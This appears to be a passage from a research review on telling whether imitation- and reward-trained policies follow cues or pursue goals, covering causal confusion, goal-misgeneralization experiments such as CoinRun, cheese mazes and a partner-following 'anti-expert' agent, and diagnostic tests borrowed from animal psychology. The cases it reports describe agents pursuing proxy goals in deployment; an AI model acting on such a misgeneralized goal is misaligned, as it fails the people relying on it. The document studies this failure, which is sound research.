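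In these experiments, policies that saw two frames still beat policies that saw one on five of the six robots, so a check only for the symptom de Haan and colleagues described, worse performance with more information, would have missed the copying. Wen and colleagues also trained policies to discard any information about the previous action that didn't help determine the next one. On Hopper, a policy trained this way predicted held-out expert actions with about ten times the error of the ordinary clone but earned more than twice the reward. This is good evidence that copying caused much of the failure.

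### Is anything confounded?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that cloned policies come to rely on past actions, but they deny that the problem is causal. A correlation is confounded when *p*(*A* | *X*) differs from *p*(*A* | do(*X*)). They looked for a confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments and found none, because the learner could observe every variable.

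In the made-up example, the gap between 0.95 and 0.10 arose from looking at the light alone. If we also look at the road, the expert never brakes when the light is on and no pedestrian is ahead, whether earlier braking or the mechanic turned the light on. The two probabilities are therefore equal once we account for both the light and the pedestrian, and a flexible enough network with unlimited data would learn to brake for pedestrians. The difficulty is that only 2 in every 200 steps have the light on without a pedestrian ahead or a pedestrian ahead with the light off.

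Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to feedback combined with either limited data or a network that can't represent the expert's rule. A feature such as the last action predicts the expert well on average, so a policy that relies on it errs mostly at the few moments when the expert does something new. Each mistake then changes what the policy sees next. They call this feedback-driven covariate shift, where covariate shift means a change in how often each kind of input occurs.

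Two bounds from earlier work by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show how much feedback can matter. Let *T* be the number of steps in a run and ε the policy's error rate in the situations the expert visited. One mistake can take a cloned policy somewhere the recordings don't cover, where it may get every remaining step wrong. Because the first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps and spoil up to *T* steps, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. DAgger also trains on the situations the policy itself reaches. If the error rate is ε there too, mistakes don't compound, and the excess loss is at most *T*ε times a constant for the harm one wrong action can do. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a constant of 1, the two limits are 10 and 0.1. These are worst cases, and cloning often does much better.

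Spencer and colleagues also repeated some of the tests with stronger training and other networks. On MountainCar, the expert scored −99.6, a plain clone −107.8, and a clone that also saw the previous action −105.4, so the extra input did no harm. The extra input may have hurt performance on a two-legged walker, where the score fell from 5,349 to 4,451, but scores varied widely between runs. They report no Atari results, so they haven't explained away the finding in Pong.

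De Haan and colleagues' own data give the objection some support. They also tried GAIL, a method in which the learner practises in the environment and tries to make its runs resemble the expert's. It learned about equally well with and without the previous action. The feedback account predicts this, because a learner that practises meets the results of its own mistakes during training.

The objection looks correct for these experiments, but it doesn't undermine the diagnosis of a cue rule. Both sides agree that the policy relies on a feature the expert's choice didn't depend on, but disagree about why training selects it. Spencer and colleagues also concede that if the expert had used information the learner can't see, de Haan and colleagues would be right, and cloning would fail even with unlimited data.

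Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study a case of this kind, where the recordings omit context that the expert knew. Suppose a doctor gives treatment 1 to one type of patient and treatment 2 to the other, and the records show only that 70% of patients got treatment 1. Those patients could all be type A or all be type B, so a policy that sees each new patient's type still can't tell which treatment that type needs. If it guesses wrong, it mistreats everyone. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that imitation can fail this badly when the context affects the reward but not what happens next, and the mix of contexts in the recordings is unknown. If the reward doesn't depend on the context, imitation can succeed, provided the recordings include every context the policy will meet.

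### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly no longer dispute what to call this problem. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) lists causal confusion, feedback-driven covariate shift and the copycat problem as variations of one problem studied under different names. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* also groups them as one family, regardless of name. *GABRIL* (2025) still uses the term "confounding variables", although its examples include the shape of nearby buildings, which the policy can see.

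Research on the causal question has continued in settings where a variable is actually hidden. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes predicting the expert's action from estimating how it would change if someone set the state. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), hidden noise affects the expert's recorded actions and is correlated with the history. A policy cloned from that history learns to predict the noise along with the expert's intentions, so it fails to match the expert.

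For robots that see everything relevant, recent evidence favours explanations based on limited data. *BPP* (2026) attributes spurious correlations in robot histories to poor coverage, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 robot policies with histories of different lengths. These were diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a movement. With 50 demonstrations of one manipulation task, longer histories lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the success rate, as in Pong. This comparison used one training run per setting. In the wider study, the disadvantage of long histories shrank with more demonstrations.

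That may not be copying, although it looks like it. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the predictability test to three simulated tasks. For older policies that output a single best guess, actions were easier to predict from past actions than the expert's were, as Wen and colleagues had found. Diffusion policies' actions were much harder to predict than the expert's, so these policies were using their past actions too little, yet their performance also dropped when they received a history.

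In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to push a block to the centre of a table and then back to where it started. With few demonstrations, long-history policies often couldn't push the block properly, but the ones that managed to push it usually remembered where to return it. This failure is closer to a capability failure than to reliance on a spurious cue. Agarwal and colleagues add that nobody has yet established rigorously how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies. So anyone whose policy gets worse with more history should run the predictability test before blaming copying.

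*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a shortcut that no amount of data removes. A small network learns to correct a large robot model from moments when a human takes over, and its training target is the human's action minus the model's action. If the small network also receives the model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and the paper proves that learning the correction is then equivalent to cloning the human from scratch. The harm still seems to come from scarce data again, since the paper's objection is that a small network can't learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers.

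### Does the policy want to repeat itself?

Behavioural cloning never rewards an outcome, so a natural first guess is that the policy follows a cue. It could still have a goal, since the expert had one and the clone might have picked it up. A copycat policy could also have a goal of its own, such as repeating its last action.

If the goal is for each action to match the last, it leads to the same behaviour as the copying rule in every situation. No test can then separate the two, and calling the rule a goal doesn't help an observer predict anything more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar case, in which a robot gets a reward for making exactly the moves it makes.

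The goal would lead to different behavior from copying if it covered a whole run, for example "change what I'm doing as seldom as possible". A car with that goal would make one turn now to avoid a long stretch of stop-and-go traffic, whereas a car that copies its last action would drive straight on. None of the experiments above included such a choice. The walker's fall is slight evidence against such a goal, because a robot that wanted to keep repeating its movements would have a reason to stay upright, but it may have lacked the skill.

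The trips that the policy completed are better evidence about the stalled cars. A policy with the goal of standing still should brake whenever the car is moving, yet even without the speed-prediction training, Codevilla and colleagues' policy completed 92% of its trips through an empty town in familiar conditions. A goal of never changing speed or direction fits no better, since those trips included turns. Another test would be to press the throttle briefly in a stalled car and then let go. A policy with the goal of standing still would brake again, while one following the cue rule should drive on once the car's speed was no longer near zero.

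For the rest of the trip, the car follows its navigation commands and usually arrives, so one could reasonably say it is trying to reach its destination. The cue rule describes only what the car does when it has almost stopped.

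## Reward-trained agents that go to the wrong place

Unlike behavioural cloning, reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so a policy trained with it is a better candidate for having a goal. The standard demonstrations are in Langosco et al. (2022) and Shah et al. (2022). In each paper, an agent that did well in training still acted skilfully when the situation changed, but it did the wrong thing. Because the agent was still skilful, lost ability is an unlikely explanation. The remaining explanations are that it was following a rule based on a cue, had the wrong goal or had a wrong belief.

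### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

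An agent that runs the length of a level will hit some coins by accident, so the number it collects means little by itself. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, which is the rate to expect from a policy that ignores the coin. This rate also gives a baseline for "low" reward, which their definition of goal misgeneralization requires but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, never defines.

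Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the coin had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment using a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents earned nearly the same average reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so they apparently collected coins only by accident.

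This is evidence against the explanation that the agent wanted the coin but wrongly believed it would be at the end. Such an agent should have taken the coin when it saw it earlier, just as the robot in the lamp room should drive to a charger in plain view. But the agent may not have recognised a coin that wasn't next to a wall, since training never required it to.

A directional habit is harder to rule out. The rule "run right, and jump when something is in the way" would have earned full reward in training and would miss the coin in the test. Skilful jumping doesn't count against this rule, because an agent that dies gets no coin, so training rewards avoiding obstacles whether or not the agent is heading for a destination. Langosco and colleagues found that agents even passed through a permeable end wall and kept running to the right, which fits a habit at least as well as a goal.

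A policy that follows a cue can keep its skills when the cue breaks, depending on what it used the cue for. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on altered versions of Atari games, most of them simplified, and every type of agent scored lower overall. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and agents learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) gives an example in which the opponent is hidden and the agent moves down and misses the ball. The agent had used the opponent's paddle to aim, so it aimed badly when the paddle was hidden. In CoinRun, the agent could still jump after the coin was moved, because the coin's position had no bearing on how to jump. Langosco and colleagues produced a capability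 failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the picture instead.

One could also say the Pong agent has the right goal but a wrong belief, since it may be trying to return the ball and misjudging where it is.

Changing the training levels largely removed the CoinRun failure. Langosco and colleagues had to randomize the coin's position in only 2% of the levels. Shah and colleagues' agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level. This suggests that the agents failed because their training levels were too uniform. It doesn't show whether they had learned a goal or a habit, since missing a reward would discourage both.

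### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when they moved it, the mouse still went to the corner.

This is better evidence of a goal than CoinRun provides, because a habit of moving up and right would soon leave the mouse stuck against a wall. These mazes have only one route between any two squares, and the route to the corner often leads away from it first. To get there in an unfamiliar maze, the mouse has to choose turns by where they lead. Following one wall would also work eventually, but it would take the mouse into every dead end along that wall.

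A wrong belief remains possible, since a mouse that wants cheese and expects it in the corner would go there too. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked more closely at one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block of squares at the upper right. They tested it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside that block and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so this network didn't ignore it.

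The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps along the path.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. But a mouse with one goal and poor eyesight might behave similarly, going to any cheese it notices and otherwise to where cheese used to be. Straight-line distance would then matter because it affects what the mouse notices. The network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step, but the picture is only 64 pixels wide and a maze can be 25 squares wide, so the cheese may be two or three pixels across. The mouse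 also sometimes stopped short of the corner, which is odd if reaching the corner was its goal.

Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the region where the cheese could appear during training, from the corner square alone to a 16-by-16 block. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A mouse trained on a small region can still do well by going to the corner first and looking for the cheese from there.

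*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a similar problem in a small grid with lava, where the goal is always at the top right during training. Its policies are decision trees, so a person can read them and check whether they use the goal's position.

### The yellow gem and the red line

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. A preferred direction or location can't explain this, because the line's position varied during training.

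Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in the experiment (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The game shrinks its picture before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so the agent often had only one visible object to go to.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the two objects disappear independently, and the agent is equally likely to reach either one first when it can see neither. An agent with no preference, which goes to whatever it can see, would then reach the gem first about 65% of the time. An agent that always prefers the gem would do so about 85% of the time. The 89% result therefore still suggests a preference for the gem, but it should be compared with 65%, not 50%.

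Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version, with five-by-five mazes, no dead ends and objects that were always visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents. They used an invisible object as a control. An agent walking to a yellow line stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most of their agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line while others still chose the gem, although their training runs differed only in random seed. This is probably because a screen makes yellow by combining red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either colour channel. Agents that used the green channel would then go to a green line. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between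 a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

So "go to yellow things" may be the wrong description of what these agents learned, even if it predicts the original result. The colour channel doesn't fully explain the agents' choices either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, so the line was visible in only one colour channel, and expected them all to make the same choice between a yellow line and a red gem. The agents split about evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

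In Brown and Young's 2026 study, which tested 298 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects, shape usually mattered more than colour, so the preference for colour isn't general. The result depended on the object. An agent trained to reach a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Preferences from an early stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target, so the most recent reward may not be enough to identify what an agent will pursue. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they couldn't measure how much an agent's preferences depend on the seed.

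The gem maze test is good evidence that the agent had some goal, since the agent found its way through unfamiliar mazes to an object that could be anywhere. But the test is weak evidence that the goal was wrong, because it didn't include the yellow line the agent had been trained to reach, and training had not favoured shape over colour. An agent whose goal was the reward might reasonably have tried the gem first.

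### Keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze called keys and chests, where opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

The agent may have learned to pursue keys for their own sake. It could also have been trying to open chests but planned badly, since the delay from collecting extra keys would reduce its reward only slightly. Langosco and colleagues discounted future rewards by 0.1% per step, so opening the last chest 50 steps late would reduce the value of that reward by only about 5%.

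The game displays the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those. This counts against a goal of having keys, because an agent with that goal would have no reason to chase keys it already had, unless it failed to distinguish them from keys in the maze. The rule "go to anything that looks like a key" explains the behaviour more simply.

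Shah and colleagues' shield experiment takes place on an open grid with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

One set of agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They gathered more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents created the unfamiliar monster-free situation themselves by surviving, without anyone changing the grid.

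Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The random agent's rate is a baseline, like the invisible coin, for how many shields an agent collects just by walking over them. The agents trained on short episodes collected more than this baseline, so the shields were attracting them.

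The agents could see the whole grid, so they weren't mistaken about whether any monsters were left. They might still have been stocking up on shields because they expected more monsters, since they had rarely seen a grid without them. An agent can hold at most ten shields, so a test could fill an agent's inventory and track what it collects next. If it was preparing for monsters, it should now switch to apples. If it keeps going to shields, it could have a goal of collecting them or just a rule of stepping toward the nearest one, which are hard to tell apart on a grid without walls.

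### Following a partner into penalties

Shah and colleagues call the partner that visited the coloured spheres in the wrong order an "anti-expert". The agent kept following it even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving, which makes a wrong belief less likely than in the other cases.

The simplest cue rule here is "stay close to the partner". Following it would also get the agent around obstacles, because the partner's path avoids them. The agent was never rewarded for following, but it was also trained to predict the partner's position relative to itself, so the network had learned the information needed to follow this rule.

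But the agent must have learned more than to stay close to its partner. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent continued to visit the spheres in the order it had been shown. To do this, it had to remember the order and find its own way. This suggests a goal such as "visit the spheres in the order the partner showed me", which would be harmful with an anti-expert.

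Shah and colleagues kept the anti-expert present throughout, so their test didn't check this. If the anti-expert had left halfway and the agent had kept repeating the wrong order alone, the case for a goal would be much stronger.

### Cheese on a dish

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the corner maze and keys and chests as simpler grid worlds and added a maze where the cheese always lies on a dish during training. They wanted to know how many training levels must distinguish the proxy goal from the intended goal before the failure disappears.

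Their first theorem explains why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the reward on each level ranges from 0 to 1, and the two goals require different behaviour on a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, it may accept this one when α is no larger than ε. The argument depends only on the policy's behaviour, so it applies equally to a cue rule that produces the same behaviour.

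In their experiments, the amount of variation needed differed from task to task:

| Task | Training levels that largely prevented the failure |
| --- | --- |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Random coin position in 2% |
| Cheese in the corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Cheese away from the corner in about 10% |
| Keys and chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | More keys than chests in about 10% |
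| Cheese on a dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Cheese and dish apart in about 1% |

These figures are for ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, and methods that seek out levels where the agent does badly usually needed fewer. In the corner maze, the mouse shifted gradually from one goal to the other, reaching the cheese in more positions as the share of varied levels rose.

The dish maze is the most persuasive evidence of a wrong goal among these cases. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues separated the cheese from the dish, mice with too little varied training went to the dish. They had to find their way through a maze where both objects could be anywhere, so a habit of going in one direction or to one place doesn't explain this. The mice also observed the cheese on a grid with no blurring or shrinking, so it is hard to argue that they wanted cheese but didn't know where it was. They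 could still have believed that the dish provided the reward, just as the robot in the lamp room could believe that lamps charge batteries.

CoinRun is the best-known case but the least persuasive, because its levels all run from left to right. An agent trying to reach the end and an agent that only runs right would take the same actions nearly all the time. They would act differently in a level where the way to the end sometimes leads left.

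## Choosing tests that separate a cue from a goal

A diagnostic test is a changed situation where the rival explanations of a failure predict different behaviour. One example would be a CoinRun level that leads left before it leads right. The policy must also still be able to use its skills in the changed situation, and the change must not give the policy a new cue to follow.

### What makes a change diagnostic

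Abdel Sadek and colleagues define formally when a level distinguishes two goals. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

argmax<sub>π</sub> *V*<sub>proxy</sub>(π; θ) ⊆ argmax<sub>π</sub> *V*<sub>intended</sub>(π; θ)

Here θ is the level and *V* is policy π's expected reward in that level under either the intended goal or the proxy goal. In any other level, at least one way of pursuing the proxy goal does worse by the intended goal. That is enough for their purpose of finding levels where training could discourage the proxy.

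In a good diagnostic test, no behaviour fits both explanations. Suppose two routes to the corner of a maze are equally short, and the cheese lies on one of them. The level counts as distinguishing, because a mouse heading for the corner may take the route without cheese. But it may also take the route with the cheese, and then the observer can't tell whether it was heading for the corner or the cheese.

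Difficulty can also make a policy look as though it has no goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through small text grids toward a goal square. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes. If a test uses a larger or more crowded layout than training did, we should expect the policy to wander somewhat more, whatever its goal.

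Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes keep the shortest path the same length, and none of them made a statistically significant difference. A similar check in the room with the lamp and charger would be to move both to the top left corner before moving the lamp alone. The robot should get there whether it follows the lamp, wants the lamp or wants to charge. If it doesn't, the new layout has probably disrupted its vision or steering, and later tests in that layout will be hard to interpret.

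An object added for a test may itself attract the policy. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some grids, and the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. When two paths to the goal were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the agent picked it up in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without the key (71.4% against 75.5%). They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A test that adds a wall or a screen needs the same kind of control, which can be done by placing the object where it blocks nothing. If the robot's path still changes, the robot is reacting to the object itself.

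### Blocking the route, or opening it

Blocking the usual route shows whether a policy can find another way to the same place. In one of Arghal and colleagues' grids, a locked door stood between the agent and the goal. The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Its instructions explained what keys and doors do, but it still had to go to the key before going to the goal.

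If a policy pushes against the barrier, the tuning test from Shah and colleagues can help check whether it merely lacks the skill to go around it. Lack of skill becomes less likely if a copy of the policy learns to get around walls after very little extra training. A U-shaped barrier is harder than a straight wall for a robot that just slides along whatever it touches, because the robot must drive away from the lamp to get out.

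Langosco and colleagues tested the agent in CoinRun with a permeable end wall. The coin had always been next to this wall, so the agent might have learned to move to the wall rather than to move right. An agent heading for the wall should stay there or come back after passing through. Every time the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right (*n* = 114).

This result favours "move right" over "move to the wall", but it doesn't show that either is a goal. An agent would go through the wall whether it wanted to be as far right as possible or pressed the right-hand button out of habit. Both explanations predict the same result in all 114 cases, so repeating the test wouldn't distinguish them.

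Even the evidence against "move to the wall" is incomplete. In training, the level ended when the agent touched the coin, so an agent heading for the wall never had to learn to stop there. Starting the agent in the middle of a level with the end wall on its left would avoid this problem, because an agent heading for the wall should then run left.

Langosco and colleagues trained the policy alongside a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. In the test, the policy's behavior did not match the critic's estimates. The estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, so anyone who had used the critic to identify the policy's goal would have expected the agent to stop there.

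### Showing the cue alone, and hiding it

The most common test puts the cue and the outcome in different places. If the policy ignores the cue and reaches the outcome, it probably wasn't relying on the cue. If it goes to the cue, the cue matters, but the test doesn't show why, as with the moved lamp. Leaving the outcome in plain view helps rule out a wrong belief about where the outcome is.

The result is often a matter of degree. The useless key attracted Arghal and colleagues' agent, but the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs in the same grids. The key affected its behavior, but collecting keys was not its goal. They also report that 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves were toward the key. Some of those moves would happen by chance, so a useful baseline is how often the agent moves toward the same square when it is empty.

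If a policy continues to the right place after a cue it has already seen is hidden, it isn't just reacting to the current image. Stopping is harder to interpret, because even a policy with memory may have needed the cue for another part of the task, as the Pong agent needed its opponent's paddle to aim. Covering an equally large but empty part of the view in a separate test helps show whether the cover alone disturbs the policy.

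Hiding the goal isn't a test worth running on some policies. Arghal and colleagues kept the whole grid visible partly because language-model agents did badly when they could see only part of it, and often backtracked for no reason. Hiding the goal from such an agent would mostly measure how well it handles missing information.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists faced this problem with animals long before it arose with neural networks. When a lever delivers food, a rat may press it to get the food, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the press. *GOALIATH* summarises two criteria that Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 for calling an action goal-directed. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its action is related to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome.

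An experimenter can test for the desire by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of whether they pressed. The rats got the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in the other. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats were later tested with a lever that no longer delivered food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group in both experiments.

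Both groups had learned to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing it now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

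*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes a version that compares two actions by the same rat. The rats learned two actions that earned different foods, then ate as much as they wanted of one food. When they could choose between the actions, again with no food delivered, they preferred the one that had earned the other food. If they had merely been full or tired, they would have slowed down on both.

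If a rat keeps pressing, the experimenter also has to check that the food lost its value. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, an aversion to the food made the rats visit the food tray less but didn't reduce their lever pressing, so the aversion had worked and the pressing was a habit. When the lever delivered food again, the rats given saline rather than a further drug pressed less, because the nauseating food now punished pressing directly. If the lever had delivered food throughout, that habit would have looked like goal-directed behaviour.

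A rat's reasons for pressing can also change over time, because goal-directed actions can become habits with extended practice (*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*). It isn't clear that neural networks change in the same way, but testing the version of the policy that failed would be safer than testing an earlier one.

Passing a devaluation test doesn't prove that an agent plans. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an agent using a successor representation would pass too. This agent stores a number *M*(*s*, *s*′) for how often it expects to visit situation *s*′ after situation *s*, with later visits counting less. It calculates the value of *s* from these numbers and the reward *R* in each later situation:

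*V*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′)

If food becomes worthless, *R* changes, so the values change at once. But if someone swaps two corridors so that the left-hand door no longer leads to the food, *M* is out of date, and the agent will keep choosing that door until it relearns *M*, even if it has seen the new corridors. An agent that planned its route would change doors as soon as it knew about the swap. A policy that passes a devaluation test but can't find a detour may be using something like a successor representation. It isn't following a cue rule, because it adjusts to what the outcome is worth.

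Devaluation is harder to apply to a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change. The rats learned to dislike the food between training and the test, which a frozen policy can't do. Changing the reward function usually has no effect on its behavior, because most policies don't observe their reward while acting. So if a game agent keeps collecting coins after they stop earning points, that doesn't show it is acting out of habit.

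The policy has to be able to observe that the outcome has lost its value. For example, one could start the charging robot with a full battery, provided it has a battery gauge. If it drives to the lamp only to charge, it should stay where it is.

Even this test may fail if training never included a full battery. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) discuss rats that had worked for food while hungry and were then made thirsty. The shift changed their behaviour only if they had previously consumed both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty, even though thirst might be expected to make them work harder for sugar water. An experimenter who didn't know this could easily conclude that the rats weren't acting on a desire.

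Devaluation has a further problem if the suspected goal is the lamp itself. A full battery makes charging worthless, but a robot whose goal is to be near lamps would still go to the lamp, just as it would under a cue rule. Devaluation can therefore show that a policy pursues the intended outcome, but it often can't distinguish a cue rule from a proxy goal.

### Feedback that the cue now misleads

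An experimenter can test for the belief by changing what the action does. *The three principles of action* gives the example of a lever that used to deliver food and now prevents its delivery. A rat pressing out of habit should keep pressing, while a rat pressing to get food should stop.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway that reversed the effect of walking. Photocells tracked a hungry chick while a motor moved a familiar food cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If the cup started 10 cm away, a chick that walked 10 cm toward it ended up 20 cm from it, while a chick that walked 10 cm away from it was caught by the cup. For 20 control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking toward it farther than usual. Within each group, half the chicks saw only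 the cup move, and half saw all their surroundings move with it.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup each time. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| What moved | Cup moved twice as far as the chick | Cup moved half as far as the chick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cup only | 35% | 99% |
| All visible surroundings | 22% | 94% |

On ten final trials with a stationary cup, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the chicks were hungry enough and could walk well enough to reach it. The control groups show that a moving cup wasn't a problem in itself. Even so, most of the chicks in the reversed runway kept chasing the cup away.

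One chick did learn to get the food. It faced the side wall and stepped sideways with its head up until it was in front of a piece of shiny tape above the cup, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup like the other chicks. It seems to have solved the problem by ignoring the cup and using the tape as a new cue, so a policy can pass this kind of test without having learned what its actions do.

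Hershberger's experiment tested the theory that animals act to make what they perceive match what they intend to perceive. On this theory, the chick intends to see the cup get closer, and its legs automatically correct any difference. Reversing the runway made each correction increase the difference. Hershberger didn't conclude that the chicks had no goal. On this theory, a chick could have a goal but only one fixed way of pursuing it, which an observer could easily mistake for having no goal.

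Allen and Bekoff, who criticised Heyes and Dickinson, also defended the chicks by arguing that getting food on about 30% of trials might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the cup works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with data from a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. They then arranged for pecking to cancel the food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, which made the pigeon resume pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief.

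The chicks and the pigeon could learn during these tests, but a frozen policy without memory would react to a receding cup the same way on the hundredth trial as on the first, whatever its goal. A frozen policy with memory may be able to use feedback from earlier in the same run, so its failure to adapt is more informative, as when Shah and colleagues' agent kept following the anti-expert into penalties. But before drawing a conclusion from such a failure, one should find another situation where feedback does make the policy change its behavior.

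### Measuring what the policy could have done

All of these tests depend on knowing what the policy is able to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by testing the skills that a task requires separately and calculating how well a model could do the whole task if it used them fully. Their score for goal-directedness is:

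GD = (E[*R*<sub>π</sub>] − E[*R*<sub>0</sub>]) / (E[*R*<sub>*c*</sub>] − E[*R*<sub>0</sub>])

E[*R*<sub>π</sub>] is the model's average reward, E[*R*<sub>0</sub>] is the average for random actions, and E[*R*<sub>*c*</sub>] is the average for the best policy with the model's level of skill. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its skills and 0 if it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the experimenters misjudged its skills.

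In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. Everitt and colleagues first had the model estimate one block's height as a separate task, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's average 17 cm and the model's average 16 cm. The model's score is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

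Most of the models tested in early 2025 didn't make full use of their skills. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without them. Prompts encouraging a model to try harder helped somewhat. The length of the text a model had to process didn't explain the drop.

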